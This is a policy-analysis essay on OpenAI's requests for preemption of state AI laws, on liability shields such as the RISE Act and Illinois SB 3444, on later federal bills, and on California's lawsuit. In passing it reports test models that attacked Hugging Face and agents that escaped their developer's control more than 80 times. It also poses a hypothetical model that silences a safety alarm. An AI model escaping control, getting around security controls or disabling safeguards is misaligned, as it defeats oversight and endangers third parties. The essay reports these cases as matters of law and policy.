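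Like OpenAI's proposal, the 2015 act is voluntary, concerns security, and is meant to make companies less afraid of talking to the government. But it protects them much less. If a hospital tells the government how thieves broke into its network, a patient cannot sue the hospital for sharing that information, but she can still sue it for leaving the network open to attack. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer that shared its model would also have escaped state security rules on how it built and released that model.

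A law modeled on the 2015 act would therefore help the developer in the chemical plant case only a little. The plant's owner could not sue the developer for telling a federal agency about the fault, and the attorney general probably could not use the March report to seek a fine. The technician could still sue for negligence. The 2015 act is a good precedent for the "strong protections" OpenAI wanted for shared information, but a poor one for preempting state rules on frontier models, which was the more valuable part of the request.

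In the podcast, Thierer cited different precedents to support the moratorium he prefers. In 1998 Congress temporarily barred multiple and discriminatory taxes on internet access, then extended the ban and eventually made it permanent. It also delayed certain kinds of regulation of commercial space travel so that a market could develop. These precedents show that Congress is willing to shield a young industry, but on Thierer's account it did not ask the companies to share anything in return.

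OpenAI sent its request to people who could not have granted preemption, the main part of it, even with a perfect precedent. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that preemption "will require an act of Congress," and the White House could only promise to support a bill. Thierer said that no bill in the previous Congress had contained preemption language, and he was not sure that supporters like him would get either preemption or a moratorium. In September 2026, Duball described Congress as still at an impasse.

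Drafting the bill would be difficult too. Roberts, who wanted preemption, warned that "AI" has no settled definition, so a careless clause could displace rules on ordinary software or miss the systems it was meant to cover. He thought one possible answer was to limit the law to the training, testing and deployment of frontier models. Thierer also thought frontier models were the easier case, because Congress could identify them by the amount of computation used to train them. He thought state rules on discrimination would be harder to preempt, because states would say that civil rights and consumer protection were theirs to regulate.

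If Congress passed such a law, it would bind the states more tightly than the companies. A company could stop sharing its models the following week, but the states would have to wait for Congress to amend the law, which might take years. A clause ending a company's protection when it stops cooperating would reduce this problem.

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that he would sign an executive order to preempt state AI laws. The same day, a lawyer argued in the National Law Review's *OpenAI's Footnote Problem* (2025) that OpenAI had already conceded in the footnote that such an order could not work. The lawyer expected the order's challengers to quote the footnote as persuasive evidence.

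That gives the footnote too much weight. A company's opinion in a policy submission does not bind judges when they interpret the Constitution. The footnote also omitted preemption by regulations that Congress has authorized. The lawyer's criticism is stronger against OpenAI than against the order. OpenAI told the White House in March that only Congress could displace state law, so it could hardly claim in December that the president's order was enough.

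## Later forms of the exchange: deemed compliance, liability shields and binding federal rules

A state can exempt companies from its own laws without Congress, and OpenAI asked California to do so five months after its White House submission. Later versions of the exchange offered companies a limit on lawsuits if they published documents, or preemption of state laws in return for binding federal rules.

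### Deemed compliance

In August 2025 the California legislature was considering Senate Bill 53, Scott Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047. On August 12, OpenAI (2025) published a summary of a letter it had sent to Governor Newsom. The company recommended that California treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if the developer had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI or had signed the European Union's AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps companies show they are meeting their duties under EU law. In March, however, OpenAI had complained about state laws modeled on the EU's rules.

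OpenAI would not have had to do anything new, because it had already signed the code and committed to working with CAISI. That objection is not decisive, since deemed compliance is meant to spare companies from doing the same work twice. But the two routes would have replaced very different amounts of state law. Developers of the most capable models who sign the EU code agree to write a safety framework and report serious incidents, so California would have got much of the conduct it wanted, although the reports would have gone to Brussels.

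The CAISI agreements that NIST has described cover testing, research and information sharing, not duties such as publishing a safety protocol. Under OpenAI's proposal, the developer in the nerve-agent case could have ignored the testers' warning and still complied with California's safety law, because it had already signed an agreement.

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, allows a form of deemed compliance. California, New York and Illinois all let developers comply by meeting a designated federal standard that is substantially equivalent to the state's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois also requires the federal standard to include outside audits at least as rigorous as its own.

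SB 53 allows deemed compliance only for reporting critical safety incidents. A developer that chooses this option but doesn't meet the federal standard violates California law. A voluntary testing agreement would not qualify, because it sets no standard for reporting incidents.

### Liability shields

On June 12, 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill offers developers immunity from lawsuits in return for disclosure, but only for AI products that licensed professionals, such as doctors and engineers, use in serving clients.

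Before deployment, a developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the product's training data, test results and limitations. It would also have to publish the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including any that users normally cannot see. It could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to give a written reason for each redaction. The developer would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failures.

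In return, Congress would make the developer immune from civil liability for the product's errors and preempt conflicting state claims. The immunity would not cover recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation, so it would mainly protect the developer from claims of ordinary negligence. If a doctor relied on a carelessly built diagnostic tool, an injured patient could sue the doctor but not the developer.

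*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) denies that this is "blanket immunity," because developers must disclose how their products work and professionals remain responsible for their advice. That defense is reasonable when a doctor can check the tool's answer. But if no competent doctor could have spotted the error, the doctor was not negligent, and the patient may have nobody to sue.

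The technician injured at the chemical plant would probably keep her claim, because the model silenced the alarm itself rather than advising a professional who was serving a client. Even if a court disagreed, the developer would lose its immunity if its failure to update its public documents had caused her injury. It would have 30 days to update them after discovering a serious new fault, but it told only a federal agency, and the accident happened seven weeks later.

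Illinois SB 3444 would have protected AI developers from liability for "critical harms" if they had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, reported that the bill applied to models trained with more than $100 million of computing. Critical harms included death or serious injury to at least 100 people, at least $1 billion in property damage, and someone's use of AI to develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The law would have ceased to apply if Congress enacted overlapping rules.

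Under these thresholds, the technician at the chemical plant could sue for negligence because she was the only person hurt. Strangely, if the gas had seriously injured a hundred workers, they would have had to prove recklessness.

The recklessness rule also weakens the incentive to look for dangers. Victims of the nerve agent could cite the federal testers' warning as evidence that the developer knew the risk and ignored it, but recklessness would be harder to prove against a developer that had avoided testing. SB 3444 would thus have left the careful company worse off, which an exchange is supposed to prevent.

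In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that the law on highly dangerous activities typically does not consider a company's state of mind. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that developers would get nearly complete protection in exchange for a "very weak requirement." Munis reported that the bill had no way to enforce the safety plan that companies were supposed to publish. Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card."

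OpenAI supported SB 3444. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice said "we support approaches like this," and Caitlin Niedermeyer testified in favor of the bill. But in May 2026, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, she said OpenAI had backed the bill to promote consistent rules and had been "silent" on the safe harbor, which some people mistook for support.

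That explanation is hard to accept in full. The shield was the bill's most prominent feature, Radice had endorsed the approach without excluding the shield, and the sponsor had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI." Still, the disavowal was explicit, and OpenAI also endorsed a stricter bill, SB 315, which Anthropic supported too and Illinois enacted that summer. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that SB 315 goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring annual independent audits. Transformer reported that New York legislators had dropped an audit requirement from their own bill after industry opposition.

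### Binding federal rules

On June 2, 2026, OpenAI proposed a new exchange with Congress, this time with real duties for companies. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recommended that federal law require frontier developers to assess severe risks, publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers and secure their models against theft. Large developers would hire an outside auditor every year. Congress would then preempt state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks," but states could still legislate on subjects such as protecting children.

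CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release, once it had enough staff and expertise. It could recommend changes but not "approve or block deployments." The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wrote that liability rules should preserve accountability for severe harms and not provide "blanket safe harbors."

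This is much better for the public than the March 2025 version. The developer in the nerve-agent case would have had to submit its model for testing and publicly explain why it ignored the warning. It could still have released the model, and California could no longer have used a frontier safety statute to stop it.

*OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by thezvi, quotes Dean Ball as saying this proposal seemed "reasonable," though OpenAI's 2025 proposal had confused him. He liked having a civilian agency do the testing, mostly without classified procedures, because he thought this would keep the testing from becoming a licensing system.

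thezvi considered the plan a serious starting point but worried about the price. Fines of a million dollars would not change the behavior of companies this large, he argued, and federal officials might enforce the law selectively or not at all. Congress might also weaken the state provisions further while negotiating over them. He could accept preemption of state rules on the same specific subjects, such as audits and transparency, but not of everything to do with frontier risk, because Congress might never act again.

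The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, pointed out that Congress can preempt state laws as soon as it passes a bill, but methods for measuring many of the risks and a body of certified assessors do not yet exist. States could therefore lose their laws before the federal system worked. OpenAI wrote that preemption should come with the federal framework "in place," but a framework could be in place on paper for years before CAISI could test every important model. The institute also noted that OpenAI had reduced liability to a single principle, although liability is what would give companies a reason to take the other duties seriously.

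Anthropic published its own framework eight days after OpenAI's. According to the institute, Anthropic would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that failed testing, so by June 2026 a major developer was willing to give the government a power that OpenAI wanted to withhold.

OpenAI's plan also had a gap, because it would have required companies to report critical incidents only if they involved deployed models. In July, OpenAI models still in testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 did not cover the attack either, an omission Wiener called a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

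On September 9, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements and promised to keep supporting state bills until Congress acted. According to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026), the requirements included prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, which would cover incidents like the one in July, and mandatory alignment evaluations as a "gate" before deployment. A gate implies that a model can fail the evaluations, whereas in June OpenAI had wanted developers to keep the final decision.

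OpenAI also changed how it talked about state legislation. In 2025 it treated state laws mainly as an obstacle. By July 2026, Lehane was praising California, New York and Illinois in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) for creating a model that Congress could copy. OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism." Lehane still warned states against "mission creep" into national security and highly technical reviews.

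### What Congress and the president did

Congress has so far granted none of this relief. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The House had approved a ten-year version that required nothing of AI companies in return.

Supporters of preemption then tried to add it to the annual defense bill, but Congress left it out. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general had objected in November, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reported that the AI provisions that passed concerned military and intelligence uses.

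On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed his executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with AI laws the administration considered onerous. Like the moratorium, it offered companies help without requiring them to cooperate.

Two days after OpenAI's blueprint appeared, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It was the first detailed congressional draft to resemble the blueprint. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks and could owe up to $1 million a day for violations.

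For three years, the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal law, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. That would preserve some of the independent enforcement that OpenAI's 2025 proposal would have removed. The three-year limit also partly addresses thezvi's worry that Congress would never act again.

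Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that the bill would turn the current minimum for state legislation into a federal maximum. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it preempted so much state law.

Over the summer, legislators kept trying to combine federal rules with preemption. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were considering a draft that would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and allowed the government to block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, but the negotiators had not published it.

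By December 4, the three leading proposals had dropped that part of the exchange. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in force. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

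The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Companies would therefore take on more liability along with their new duties. None of these proposals is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. But these legislators want to impose duties without exempting companies from state law.

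### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions, and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the suit "appears to single out" one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

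The suit rests on two general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that endangers or obstructs the public. Bonta is seeking civil penalties and court orders to stop the conduct. Barmann reports that Bonta is also seeking damages, but the complaint's title does not mention them.

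Most of the proposed forms of relief would not have stopped this suit:

| Form of relief | Would it have barred the suit? |
|---|---|
| Preemption in OpenAI's March 2025 proposal | Probably not. Neither law focuses on frontier model security. |
| The undefined "liability protections" in the same proposal | Possibly, if Congress had read them broadly. |
| Deemed compliance, as OpenAI requested it | Probably not, if "state requirements" meant rules written for AI developers. |
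| Deemed compliance under SB 53 | No. It covers only incident reporting. |
| RISE Act | No. The attack did not arise from a professional's work for a client. |
| A California version of SB 3444 | Probably not. Bonta does not need to prove a disaster on that scale. |
| Preemption in OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint | Probably not, but OpenAI would have an argument. |
| Preemption in the Great American AI Act draft | Probably not, because of the word "specifically." |

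The request to Newsom is less clear than it looks, because courts usually read "requirements" in a federal preemption clause to include common-law duties. A California court could read the word differently in a California statute, but a careful legislator would have avoided it.

Under either 2026 proposal, OpenAI's best argument would be that the orders Bonta wants would in effect be state regulation of frontier development, whatever law they were based on, if they told the company how to isolate and monitor its experimental models. Bonta could answer that the Unfair Competition Law applies equally to a car dealer and does not "specifically" regulate AI. That answer should be enough under the draft act, which uses that word. The blueprint does not, so OpenAI would have more room to argue that a suit over loss of control seeks to regulate a frontier safety risk. OpenAI's own statement that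 companies should remain accountable for severe harms would weaken its case.
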